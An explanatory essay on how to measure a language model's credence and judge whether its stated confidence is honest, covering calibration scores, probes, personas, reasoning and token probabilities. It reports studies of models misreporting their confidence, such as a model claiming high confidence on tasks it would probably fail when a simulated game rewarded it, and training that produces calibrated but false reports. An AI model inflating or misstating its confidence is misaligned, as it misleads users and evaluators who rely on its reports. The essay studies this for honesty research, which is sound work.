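# Measuring a language model's internal credence as the benchmark for honest confidence

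## Stated confidence, credence and accuracy

When a user asks a large language model how sure it is of an answer, it usually produces a figure or a phrase, such as "90%", "fairly confident" or "I might be wrong". People act on such statements, and whether they should depends on how often the model is right when it makes them. Whether the model reported honestly depends instead on whether the statement matches its own degree of belief, which the user cannot see.

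One small exchange contains all the quantities involved. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for the remainder of 23 divided by 4. The model answered 3 and gave its confidence as "medium", which counted as a probability of 0.5. That is its *stated confidence*. The answer is right, so the outcome is 1 (a wrong answer would be 0), and *accuracy* is the average of such outcomes over a set of answers. The remaining quantity is *credence*: the model's own degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that 3 was the correct remainder. Nothing in the exchange discloses it. It may have been 0.5, in which case the word was honest, or it may have been 0.99, with "medium" a habit left over from training. (Whether a language model has credences at all is disputed; suppose for now that it does.)

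### Four cases

In a simplified case, the model answers a hundred questions of this sort with the same credence in each answer and states the same confidence every time.

| Credence | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Does the statement fit the world? | Does it fit the credence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | no | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | yes | no |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | no | no |

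With 0.7 throughout, the model is right and honest. It gets thirty questions wrong, but there is no fault in its confidence.

The model at 0.9/0.9/0.6 is honest but mistaken. Its stated 90% would mislead anyone who relied on it, but it matched what the model believed. The whole discrepancy is between the model's credence and its accuracy, which makes it a *credence error*. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that a decision maker may hold miscalibrated beliefs in good faith. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, likewise allows that an inaccurate model can be honest. Bad calibration therefore does not show that a report is dishonest. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such confident errors "honest mistakes" and hold that only further knowledge can remove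 them. That seems too strong here, because a model that learned how often it errs on remainders could lower its credence to 0.6 without getting any more remainders right.

Good calibration does not establish that a model's report is honest. A model could be 90% sure of its answers, state 70%, and be right 70% of the time. Its calibration would be perfect and its report false, because the *reporting error*, the gap between stated confidence and credence, cancels the credence error. Lin and colleagues describe one way this could arise, in which a model imitates a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. Their own training method suggests another. They trained GPT-3 to state, for each answer, its average accuracy on that type of problem, and they acknowledged that this might put a low-confidence label on 10 × 10 = 100, because the model finds most two-digit multiplication hard.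 A model that learned to do this perfectly would be calibrated over the whole type while understating its confidence in the one answer it was sure of. Lin and colleagues thought misrepresentation unlikely in a model that is well calibrated on diverse questions. Diverse questions do make it harder to succeed by copying a human, but they are less of an obstacle to a model that states its average accuracy, since that average is a fact about the model itself and carries over to any question of the same type.

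In the last case, 0.6/0.9/0.6, the model's credence matches its accuracy, but its stated confidence is higher than both. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) tested a similar case in *The Confidence Game*. They told a language model its true probability of success on each task, in a simulated game that rewarded the model whenever a user gave it the task. On tasks it would probably fail, the model still claimed high confidence 56% of the time. If the model believed the probability it was given, ignorance cannot explain the overstatement.

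Without the credence column, the first and third rows of the table are identical, and so are the second and fourth. An evaluator who has only the model's statements and an answer key sees stated confidence of 0.7 with accuracy of 0.7, or 0.9 with 0.6, and can't tell the honest model from the misreporting one, even with a larger sample. The same problem arises in Arghal and colleagues' second experiment, which used real mathematics questions. When asked directly, the model stated a mean confidence of 0.822 and had an accuracy of 0.726, a gap of 0.096. Inside the game, the gap doubled to 0.192, which is good evidence that incentives changed the reports. The original gap of 0.096 could be honest error, inflation or some of each, and working out how much is due to each requires a measure of the model's credence.

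### What the standard scores measure

Researchers summarise confidence with a few scores, which they compute from whether each answer was correct and a number assigned to it, usually the model's stated confidence.

*Expected calibration error* groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size.

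If a model states 0.9 confidence in each of ten answers and 0.6 in each of another ten, and six answers in each group are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 for the first group and 0 for the second. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group, which is (10 × 0.3 + 10 × 0) / 20 = 0.15.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

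Suppose a model gives one answer with 0.5 confidence and is right, then gives another with 0.9 confidence and is wrong. The squared errors are (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (0.25 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.53.

A perfectly calibrated model can still have a Brier score above zero. A model that states 0.7 confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time scores 0.21, because the score also rewards stating confidence closer to 0 or 1 when the outcomes justify it.

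*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Assigning the figures at random gives 0.5 on average.

Suppose a model's two right answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and its two wrong answers have scores of 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75.

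A model can be perfectly calibrated and still have an AUROC no better than chance. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that states 0.6 confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time, which gives a reader no way to tell which answers to doubt. In the studies they reviewed, AUROC on realistic factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. But in their simulation, with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. AUROC is also limited as a test of honesty because it depends only on the order of the confidence figures. A model that halved every credence before stating it would get the same score as one that reported its credences faithfully.

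Under a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster never scores worse on average by reporting its true belief than by reporting something else (*Minimal Superior Penalties*, 2026). Under a *strictly* proper rule, every other report scores worse on average. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, proves that the Brier score, where lower is better, is strictly proper. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*, its expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is lowest only when *p* = *q*.

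If a model's credence in an answer is 0.7 and it reports 0.7, its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 0.9 instead, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

Expected calibration error is not proper. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.8 in each of ten events and 0.2 in each of ten others, and that seven of the first group and three of the second occur. Honest reports give an error of 0.1, purely by chance. Reporting 0.5 for every event gives an error of 0, because half of them occurred, even though it discards the forecaster's information about which events were more likely. The Brier score correctly favours the honest reports, at 0.22 against 0.25 (lower is better). According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), every previously known calibration measure could favour a miscalibrated predictor over a truthful one. For forecasts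 made in sequence, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) has since constructed measures under which the advantage of misreporting approaches zero as the number of forecasts grows.

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best policy only in expectation, judged by the forecaster's own credence, so a better score doesn't show that a report was honest. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9, states 0.7, and is right 70% of the time. Given its credence, its expected Brier score is 0.09 if it reports 0.9 and 0.13 if it reports 0.7, where lower is better. But at its actual accuracy, reporting 0.7 scores 0.21 on average and reporting 0.9 scores 0.25, so the model would rank higher on a leaderboard by misreporting its credence.

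### Credence in an event and credence in an answer

The credence discussed so far is the model's credence that its own answer is correct. Other studies measure credence in an event, such as rain tomorrow. Yamin and colleagues, for example, ask models for the probability that a patient has a given condition and compare it with whether the patient has it. In these studies, the frequency of the event takes the place of accuracy. Rain should fall on about three in ten of the days with a 30% forecast.

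For a yes-or-no question, a model's credence in the proposition determines its credence in its answer. A model with a credence of 0.3 in rain, which therefore answers "no", has a credence of 0.7 in that answer. A reader who mistakes the 0.3 for credence in the answer will think the model seriously doubts its answer when it is fairly confident. Open-ended questions do not allow this conversion, because a credence of 0.4 in the model's answer does not determine how the other 0.6 is divided among the alternatives.

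An answer alone reveals very little about a system's credence. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one that is most probable under the system's own model of the world. By that definition, a system with a credence of 0.51 in rain and one with a credence of 0.99 both answer honestly by saying "yes", and they can be told apart only by asking for a probability.

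Research on forecasting events also uses terms that are easy to confuse with the ones used here. *AlphaBet* (2026), on training models to forecast, separates an "information gap", caused by evidence the model did not retrieve, from a "reporting gap", the difference between its forecast and the best forecast that the retrieved evidence supports. A model that misreads its evidence and honestly reports the resulting credence has a reporting gap, but it has no reporting error in the sense used here.

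### Honest confidence defined by accuracy

Not all researchers would sort the four cases as the table does. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) lists some definitions under which a model need only state what it believes, and others that include calibration or accurate information. Some researchers go further and define honest confidence by accuracy. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) set the target confidence for a question equal to the model's expected accuracy on it, so a model that reports 80% should have an 80% chance of answering correctly. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) had already trained models this way in *Alignment for Honesty*. If nine in ten sampled answers to "Who was the first president of the USA?" were correct, the model learned to answer George Washington and state that it was about 90% confident.

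Yang and colleagues used correctness as a proxy for knowledge because they could check whether a model answered correctly but had no reliable view of what it knew internally. *Truthful AI* (2021) makes a similar argument for regulators. It defines an honest system as one that states only what it believes and a truthful system as one that avoids stating falsehoods. It favours standards of truthfulness, partly because a developer who wanted a system that could lie undetected could build one whose beliefs nobody can interpret.

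The accuracy-based definition reverses two of the verdicts. The model at 0.9/0.9/0.6 fails, although it reported what it believed, and the model at 0.9/0.7/0.7 passes. This is often the sensible result for a user who only wants to know how far to trust an answer, since a calibrated 70% is more useful than a sincere 90%. The definition works less well where there is no answer key. For economic forecasts and open problems in science, which Lin and colleagues mention, nobody can compute the accuracy when the confidence matters. Training on questions with known answers does not guarantee honesty on the rest, as Friedl and colleagues prove. Even if every evaluation during training is correct, a training method that does not favor one equally capable system over another may produce one that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of reporting its own belief, and the two differ wherever the evaluator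 would be wrong.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) objects that training towards correctness injects new knowledge of the task and may discard the model's original beliefs. Even when training leaves those beliefs alone, it can move the model's stated confidence away from them, as Ni and colleagues' procedure shows. They first train a confidence output to match answer frequency, the share of repeated samples in which the model gives the same answer in meaning, and then correct that output against a small set of answers marked right or wrong. The parameters that produce the answers stay frozen. If answer frequency is a fair measure of credence, and it is 0.9 where accuracy is 0.7, the second stage deliberately produces a calibrated misreport by moving the stated confidence to 0.7 while the belief stays at 0.9.

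Developers sometimes want a model to have accurate credences and also to report them faithfully. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, includes both requirements under the word "calibrated". Claude's uncertainty should fit the evidence, and its statements should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. A model with a credence of 0.9, a stated confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.7 fails both requirements, even though its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

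To judge whether a model states its confidence honestly, an evaluator needs a number for its credence, and every available measure is indirect. Researchers use the probabilities a model assigns to its next words, how often an answer recurs, readings of its internal activations, or the bets it accepts. Yamin and colleagues recount that economists who study human beliefs also regard validation as difficult, because beliefs are unobservable and asking about them may shape them. "Faithful calibration" scores have the same problem. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) describes one that takes the average gap between how decisive each sentence sounds and the model's "intrinsic confidence" in it, and subtracts it from 1. That intrinsic confidence is itself an estimate. If a model has a credence of 0.9 and honestly states 90%, but the credence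 measure gives 0.7, the score will show an overstatement of 0.2 that the model never made.

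## Deciding what would count as the model's credence

Suppose a model is advising on whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, and it puts the chance of disease at 60%. A *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a quantity from the model's internal activations, gives 80%. When someone offers the model bets on the diagnosis, it chooses as a person with a credence of 70% would. To judge whether the 60% was honest, an evaluator must first decide which of the other two numbers, if either, is the model's credence. That depends on what a credence is, what exactly holds it, and when.

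### An internal state or a pattern in behaviour

Realists think a credence is an internal state that represents how likely the model takes a proposition to be and helps cause what the model says and does. Interpretationists think the model has whatever credences best predict its behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts from a version of interpretationism by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

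Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, illustrate the difference with an example in which a user mentions a personal detail and the model brings it up later. An interpretationist can attribute a belief to the model based on the later remark. A realist may agree, but would also look for an internal representation of the detail that helped produce the remark.

In an essay on the psychology of language models, Wilder points out that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and that any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences. For example, a model that refuses every bet on rain may have a low credence in rain, or it may just avoid gambling. Interpretationists therefore need a standard of rational behaviour to limit which beliefs they may infer from which choices.

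Interpretationists and realists can disagree about whether a model's report is honest. Suppose a model's internal state registers 0.9, but the model states 70% and bets as though the probability were 0.7. An interpretationist has no reason to call the report false, because it matches the model's behaviour. A realist would find a reporting error of 0.2. Someone looking for concealed beliefs therefore has to take the realist's view, although it is harder to apply. The interpretationist's view is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the stated figure predicts what the model will do.

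### Three claims about attributing credences

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute credences to models mean it literally, that models may plausibly have credences, and that even if they do, the usual methods of measuring them may get them wrong.

"The model is 75% sure" should be read literally, because the alternatives fail. It can't be shorthand for a next-word probability, since researchers also attribute credences about things like who directed a film. It also can't mean merely that the model produces a usefully calibrated number, because Lin and colleagues' worry about imitated calibration makes sense only if the model has a confidence of its own to misrepresent.

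Keeling and Street conclude that the evidence doesn't settle whether models have credences. A model that navigates an environment described in text might have degrees of confidence about the layout, or it might rely on statistical patterns in language. Probes can predict better than chance from a model's activations whether a sentence is true. This shows that the activations contain information about truth, but not that the information works as a belief or comes in degrees.

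The third claim matters most to an evaluator. Keeling and Street examine three methods, beginning with stated confidence. A model picks its words at random, weighted by probability, so any single report of confidence is partly luck. Answer frequency depends on *temperature*, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less even. If a model splits 70 to 30 between two one-word answers at a temperature of 1, it will split about 84 to 16 at 0.5 and 60 to 40 at 2, though the model itself has not changed.

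Token probabilities have a different problem, because they are probabilities of words, while a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition. Suppose a model is asked whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.45, "Sure" 0.15, "No" 0.20, "Probably" 0.12 and irrelevant words 0.08. Its credence could be 0.45 if only "Yes" counts, 0.60 if "Sure" is added, or 0.75 if that sum is divided by the total for "Yes", "Sure" and "No" (0.60 / 0.80). All three calculations leave out "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the proposition, and rewording the question may change every figure.

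Luck in a single report is ordinary measurement noise, and an evaluator can reduce it by asking many times. Keeling and Street accept that sampling from the full distribution at a temperature of 1 avoids the distortion in answer frequencies. Two objections remain. Nobody has explained why an answer frequency or a token probability should equal a credence, and wording affects the result. The first objection means that the methods come without a guarantee, but it doesn't show that they usually fail. An evaluator can test for the second by varying the wording.

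More recent evidence favours the methods, at least on the interpretationist view. Smolin and Wilder used a latent-variable model to infer one number per case from many responses. They found that, in the most capable language models, a single stated probability had most of that number's predictive power. This doesn't resolve the realist's version of the doubt, because a language model that consistently understated its credence, in words and in choices, could produce the same result.

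### Four criteria for an internal measure

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria that a realist should use to judge whether an internal representation is belief-like. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the values read from the representation to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, such as whether Paris is in France. If the values are credences, they should score well under a strictly proper scoring rule. The requirement covers only settled and easy questions, so a model can meet it and still have badly wrong credences about economics or next year's elections.

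*Coherence* requires the values to be consistent with one another. If the value for "Paris is in France" is 0.9, the value for "Paris is not in France" should be about 0.1, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup". *Uniformity* requires one decoding method to work across subjects, so that a probe developed on cities also works on numbers or job applicants. *Use* requires the model to draw on the representation when it produces its output, as a person draws on a belief.

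A measure can meet the accuracy criterion and still fail coherence. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to tell true sentences from false ones. The probes were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts that contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even where they had given the probes some training on other negated sentences. The probes had picked up something that correlated with truth in simple affirmative sentences but not in negated ones.

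An evaluator can check coherence without knowing the right answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so the credences in the two should add up to 1. But a readout of what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent as a readout of what the model believes, and it would mislead the evaluator on the questions where the two differ.

Researchers test whether a model uses a representation by altering it and watching the output. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If shifting its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes it recommend a newspaper instead, the model was probably relying on that representation. The test is harder to interpret when nobody knows the model's aims, since an honest model and a deceptive one would both rely on accurate beliefs but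 give different answers.

Uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. A model might track truth in a different way for each subject, and Herrmann and Levinstein cite one study as weak evidence of this. In that study, the direction in activation space that separated true statements about cities from false ones differed between affirmative and negated statements. Such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but checking a probe on geography would be no assurance that it could measure the model's credence in a diagnosis.

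An evaluator without access to a model's internals can still check whether its stated probabilities, answer frequencies and bets are accurate on easy questions, coherent under negation, and consistent across subjects. Only the direct test of use requires access to the activations.

### The sceptic's case

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for a language model's credences at all. Herrmann and Levinstein quote Murray Shanahan's argument that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". They reply that this confuses what a model is trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favored humans who left descendants, and humans came to track the truth in some domains because that helped them do so. A model could likewise track truth because doing so helps it predict text. This reply shows only that a model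 could have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out to have no representation that meets their criteria, in which case they think talk of beliefs would probably not be very useful.

Another objection, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, is the problem of symbol grounding. If a model's only inputs are text, it is unclear how anything inside it could be about kidneys or Paris. Some defenders reply that words can refer to things through their links to the world outside the speaker, and that a model's words might share those links. Others hold that a state gets its meaning from its role among other states, and a model could have states with such roles without having eyes or hands.

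A sceptic can accept every successful prediction and still refuse to call the number used to make it a belief, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute by speaking of "quasi-beliefs". Much of an audit remains valid if the number is treated as a quasi-belief. If a model's stated confidence is 60% but it consistently chooses as though the probability were 90%, its statement will mislead a user about what it is going to do, whether or not the 90% is a real belief. The sceptic's view does rule out the further charge that the model was insincere.

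### The weights, the conversation or the persona

A deployed model has many conversations at once, and it may report a credence of 0.3 in a proposition in one conversation and 0.8 in another. If the credence belongs to the trained weights, the model is inconsistent, or its credence is some average of the two. If it belongs to the conversation, there are two credences, and both reports may be honest.

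According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers argues against the weights as a candidate because they are an abstract object, they don't change as a conversation proceeds, and their outputs vary too much between contexts to fit one character. The hardware is also a poor candidate, since one conversation may run in New York, then Texas, then California, on chips that serve other users at the same time. Chalmers favours the conversation thread, while Beckmann and Butlin prefer the *virtual instance*, one model running in one conversation. If a service switches models partway through a conversation, the thread continues but the instance does not. An evaluator should therefore check that the measure estimates the credence of the same model that stated the confidence.

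Jonathan Birch has objected that only the transcript and the weights carry over from one step of a conversation to the next, which is too little for any lasting believer to exist. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the model's attention mechanism also carries forward internal information from earlier words. In a small experiment, they edited the stored activations from a model's earlier turns without changing the transcript. When they asked the model who it was, its answer changed from "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials before the edit to "language model" in all ten after it. Without such an edit, though, the same weights will compute essentially the same activations from the same text, so an evaluator can recreate the state of a conversation by replaying all of it, including any hidden reasoning.

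Personas complicate this further, since a model playing Charles Darwin may assert that light travels through an ether. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether role-play changes what a model represents as true. They trained probes on true and false statements and scaled the readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Then they examined falsehoods that a historical character would have believed.

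Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers per character raised its readings for these falsehoods by only 0.05, and the model defended them 14% of the time when challenged. By comparison, in *emergent misalignment*, where narrow training on harmful material makes a model broadly malicious, readings for falsehoods about historical evil rose by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time. These results suggest that a model playing Darwin is mostly acting, and that its confident remarks about the ether are a poor guide to its own credence.

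After deeper character training, the model defended its character's false beliefs 62% of the time, more often than the misaligned model defended its own false claims, but the probe readings rose by only 0.12. An interpretationist could reasonably say this model had largely adopted the beliefs, while a realist who trusted the probe would say it had moved only a little towards them.

It is uncertain how far to trust the probe. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Lampinen and colleagues, who found that the direction encoding whether a claim is true depends on the persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports a similar dependence for character traits such as assertiveness, and warns that probes may get worse as a model moves away from its usual assistant persona. Sturgeon and colleagues retrained their probes for each fine-tuned model, which reduces the problem, but used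 the original probe when a prompt alone induced the persona.

### Before or after reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a credence can change as they do. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the probability that a model will solve a problem, given only the question, from the probability that its answer is correct, given the question, the reasoning and the answer. A model about to multiply 37 by 48 might have a credence of 0.7 that it will succeed and, after checking its work, a credence of 0.98 that 1,776 is correct. These credences don't conflict because they are about different propositions. When the question is whether it will rain tomorrow, the model's credence may change as it reasons, but the proposition stays the same.

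Two experiments in 2026 seem to give conflicting results about how much a model's reasoning affects the probability it reports. Smolin and Wilder tested Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 on three kinds of case: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average. They used 30 cases of each kind. For each case, they had the model write five separate reasoning passages, without asking it to settle on a number, and then drew five independent probability reports from the end of each passage. The choice of passage accounted for about half the variance in the reports on a given case.

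Suppose one passage leads to reports of 0.3 and 0.5, and another to 0.5 and 0.7. The four reports have a variance of 0.02. The averages for the two passages, 0.4 and 0.6, have a variance of 0.01, so half the variance lies between passages. The share would be the same if all the differences were a tenth as large, so reasoning may move the model's probability only slightly even when the share is one half.

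Different passages of reasoning might have changed only how the model put its confidence into numbers. To check, Smolin and Wilder also collected decisions from each branch, then used the probability reports to predict the decisions and vice versa. Predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when the report and the decision came from the same branch, which suggests that the reasoning affected more than how the model reported its confidence. Reports and decisions from a different branch usually had some predictive value too. Conversations that share weights and a prompt therefore seem to have much in common, though each also adds something of its own.

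Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, came closer to the opposite conclusion with EF-32B, a model trained to forecast events. They inserted an empty reasoning passage after the question to make the model answer immediately, and compared these answers with its normal forecasts, using ten runs of each. Its average confidence on each question was nearly the same either way, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test set and 0.87 and 0.78 on two sets of unfamiliar questions. On the main set, the immediate answer matched the model's most common reasoned answer 67% of the time, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

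"Largely fixed" describes the confidence better than the answers, since a third of the answers on the main set differed. Where the answers differed, the two confidence figures refer to different propositions, so their similarity can't show that a single credence stayed the same.

Part of the conflict arises because the two teams calculated different things. Sarfati and colleagues averaged over ten runs and compared questions, while Smolin and Wilder compared runs of the same case. Suppose a model's average confidence on three questions is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a reasoning passage moves any single run up or down by 0.1. The averages with and without reasoning will correlate almost perfectly, even though the passage can account for much of the variation within each question.

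The tasks also differ. The forecasting prompts already contained retrieved news articles. A smaller model from the same family was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and about 30% of the time when they didn't, so there was often little left to work out by reasoning. In Werewolf, a player has to combine what several people said over several rounds. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast within the same models. They could decode the final answer from the activations near the start of the reasoning on questions that mostly needed recall, but the answer emerged gradually on graduate-level science questions. This difference between tasks can't be the whole explanation, because the kidney prompts also contained all the patient's information.

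The models may also matter. EF-32B's developers had trained it on forecasting questions of the same form, which could have taught it to settle on an answer while reading the prompt. Gemma and DeepSeek are general-purpose models. The timing also varies among general-purpose models. According to *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), Gemma 4 26B often settled on its final answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b only after 43% to 68%.

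Model size doesn't reliably predict the timing. Boppana and colleagues could decode answers earlier in larger models. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that in a 7-billion-parameter model, the readout a quarter of the way through the reasoning was barely better than guessing the most common letter (0.294 against 0.267), though one of the experiment's controls failed. But in *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), where evidence arrived in steps, the smaller of two models committed sooner. On one dataset, it passed 0.7 confidence after the first step in 46% of runs, against 13% for the larger model. An evaluator can't assume that a timing result from one model or task applies to another.

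Honesty should be judged against the credence the model has when it states its confidence. If its credence rises from 0.6 to 0.9 as it reasons, a measurement taken before the reasoning will make an honest 90% look inflated. Measuring after the reasoning can also mislead, because by then the model may only be repeating a conclusion it has already written down. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that in reasoning models, nearly all the probability at the answer position falls on one option.

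### What to write down before measuring

Before measuring anything, an auditor should record the proposition, the entity, the moment and the context, and whether the verdict will be based on an internal state or on behaviour. The record for the kidney patient might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposition | This patient has chronic kidney disease by the clinic's laboratory criteria (not "the model's recommendation is correct") |
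| Entity | One named version of the model, in one conversation, in its usual assistant persona |
| Moment | After the reasoning ends, just before the model states a probability |
| Context | The system prompt, the patient's record and the full reasoning passage, with a temperature of 1 and no restriction on sampling |

If the model reasons afresh for each sample, the frequency of an answer averages over many possible conversations, so it doesn't estimate the credence the model has in one particular conversation. To estimate that, the auditor would have to keep the reasoning from that conversation fixed and resample only what comes after it.

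## Reading credence from token probabilities

Before a language model writes each *token* (a word or part of a word), it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An evaluator can ask the model whether a proposition is true, read these probabilities at the point where the answer would begin, and separately add up the probabilities of tokens that mean yes and tokens that mean no. Suppose the question is "Does this patient have chronic kidney disease?" and the model gives these probabilities.

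| Next token | Probabilities | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Assent: "Yes", "yes", "Indeed" | 0.42, 0.10, 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Denial: "No", "no" | 0.25, 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Anything else | 0.16 | 0.16 |

One option is to take the assent total, 0.54, as the credence that the patient has the disease. By the same rule, the credence that the patient doesn't have it would be 0.30, and the two would add up to only 0.84. Dividing each by 0.84 makes them add up to 1, with 0.64 for having the disease and 0.36 for not having it.

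Renormalising ignores the remaining 0.16, some of which may be informative. "The", for example, could open a sentence such as "The blood results point that way". The credence would be 0.70 if the whole remainder were assent and 0.54 if it were all denial. The uncertainty is much larger when the model usually declines to answer. With 0.06 on assent, 0.04 on denial and 0.90 on refusals, the renormalised credence is 0.60, but it is calculated from only a tenth of the distribution. An evaluator should therefore report the remainder along with the credence.

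### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define a model's credence as the renormalised figure. Their proposal, the *Minimal Assent Connection*, ties the strength of a belief to how likely the model is to assent when someone asks about it:

credence in *p* = *as*(*p*) / (*as*(*p*) + *ds*(*p*))

Here *as*(*p*) is the total probability of all the ways of assenting to "Is it the case that *p*?", including phrases such as "I couldn't agree more", and *ds*(*p*) is the total for denying it. Telling the model to answer only "yes" or "no" would be simpler, but it would change the text the model is responding to. For practical use, a *Yes-No approximation* counts only those two words. In the kidney example it gives 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.25) = 0.63, close to the full figure, though it may be further off for other models and questions.

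Hofweber and colleagues leave answers such as "I am quite sure that it is" out of the sums because they want to test whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credence. If those expressions helped to determine the credence, the test would be partly circular.

The definition allows incoherent credences. A model might have a credence of 0.64 that the patient has the disease and, when asked the opposite question, 0.45 that the patient doesn't. Hofweber and colleagues would count this against the model's rationality, not the definition. But the model may tend to answer "yes" to any question, which would inflate both figures. An evaluator who suspects this can ask both questions and average the two estimates that the patient has the disease, here 0.64 and 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, to get a credence of about 0.60.

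Hofweber and colleagues also restrict the definition to "revealed belief" and accept that it fails for models that can lie. This is a serious restriction for a test of honesty. A model that has learned to exaggerate the risk of disease may raise both its probability of "yes" and the percentage it states, so that the two agree. Agreement therefore doesn't rule out misreporting, although a large disagreement does show that the model's yes-or-no answers are inconsistent with its stated confidence.

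### Tokens and propositions

Keeling and Street object that models assign probabilities to tokens, whereas credences are about propositions. Counting every synonym of "yes" and "no" doesn't answer this objection. The formula still leaves out hedges such as "probably", and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to include them. A 70% probability of "yes" is hard to combine with a 12% probability of "probably", because the 12% is the chance of the word, and the word itself expresses a degree of belief.

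This matters more when the model hedges more often. Suppose the other 18% in their example goes to "no". Leaving out "probably" gives a credence of 0.80, counting it as a full "yes" gives 0.82, and counting it as 0.7 of a "yes" gives 0.78. If the model puts 0.80 on "probably", 0.15 on "yes" and 0.05 on "no", the same three methods give 0.75, 0.95 and 0.71.

Summing over synonyms also doesn't correct for the effect of the question's wording. An evaluator can ask the question in several wordings and report the spread of the resulting probabilities, but averaging them makes sense only if the wordings don't share a bias.

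Even with perfect synonyms and a single agreed question, a model's probability of saying "yes" can differ from its credence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in a proposition and was trained with rewards for correct answers. If it says "yes" with probability *a*, its expected accuracy is 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*) = 0.3 + 0.4*a*, which is highest when *a* = 1. The best policy is therefore always to say "yes", and the evaluator would read a credence of 1 instead of 0.7.

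Training on text prediction alone instead creates an incentive for calibration. Suppose a *base model*, which has had only this training, puts 70% on its preferred answers when they are right 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of those answers would reduce its prediction error. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that training should therefore already have made this correction, provided the model can tell from the question how likely it is to give each answer. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement remains. They conjecture, but do not prove, that training makes all such improvements, and their experiments on base models support this.

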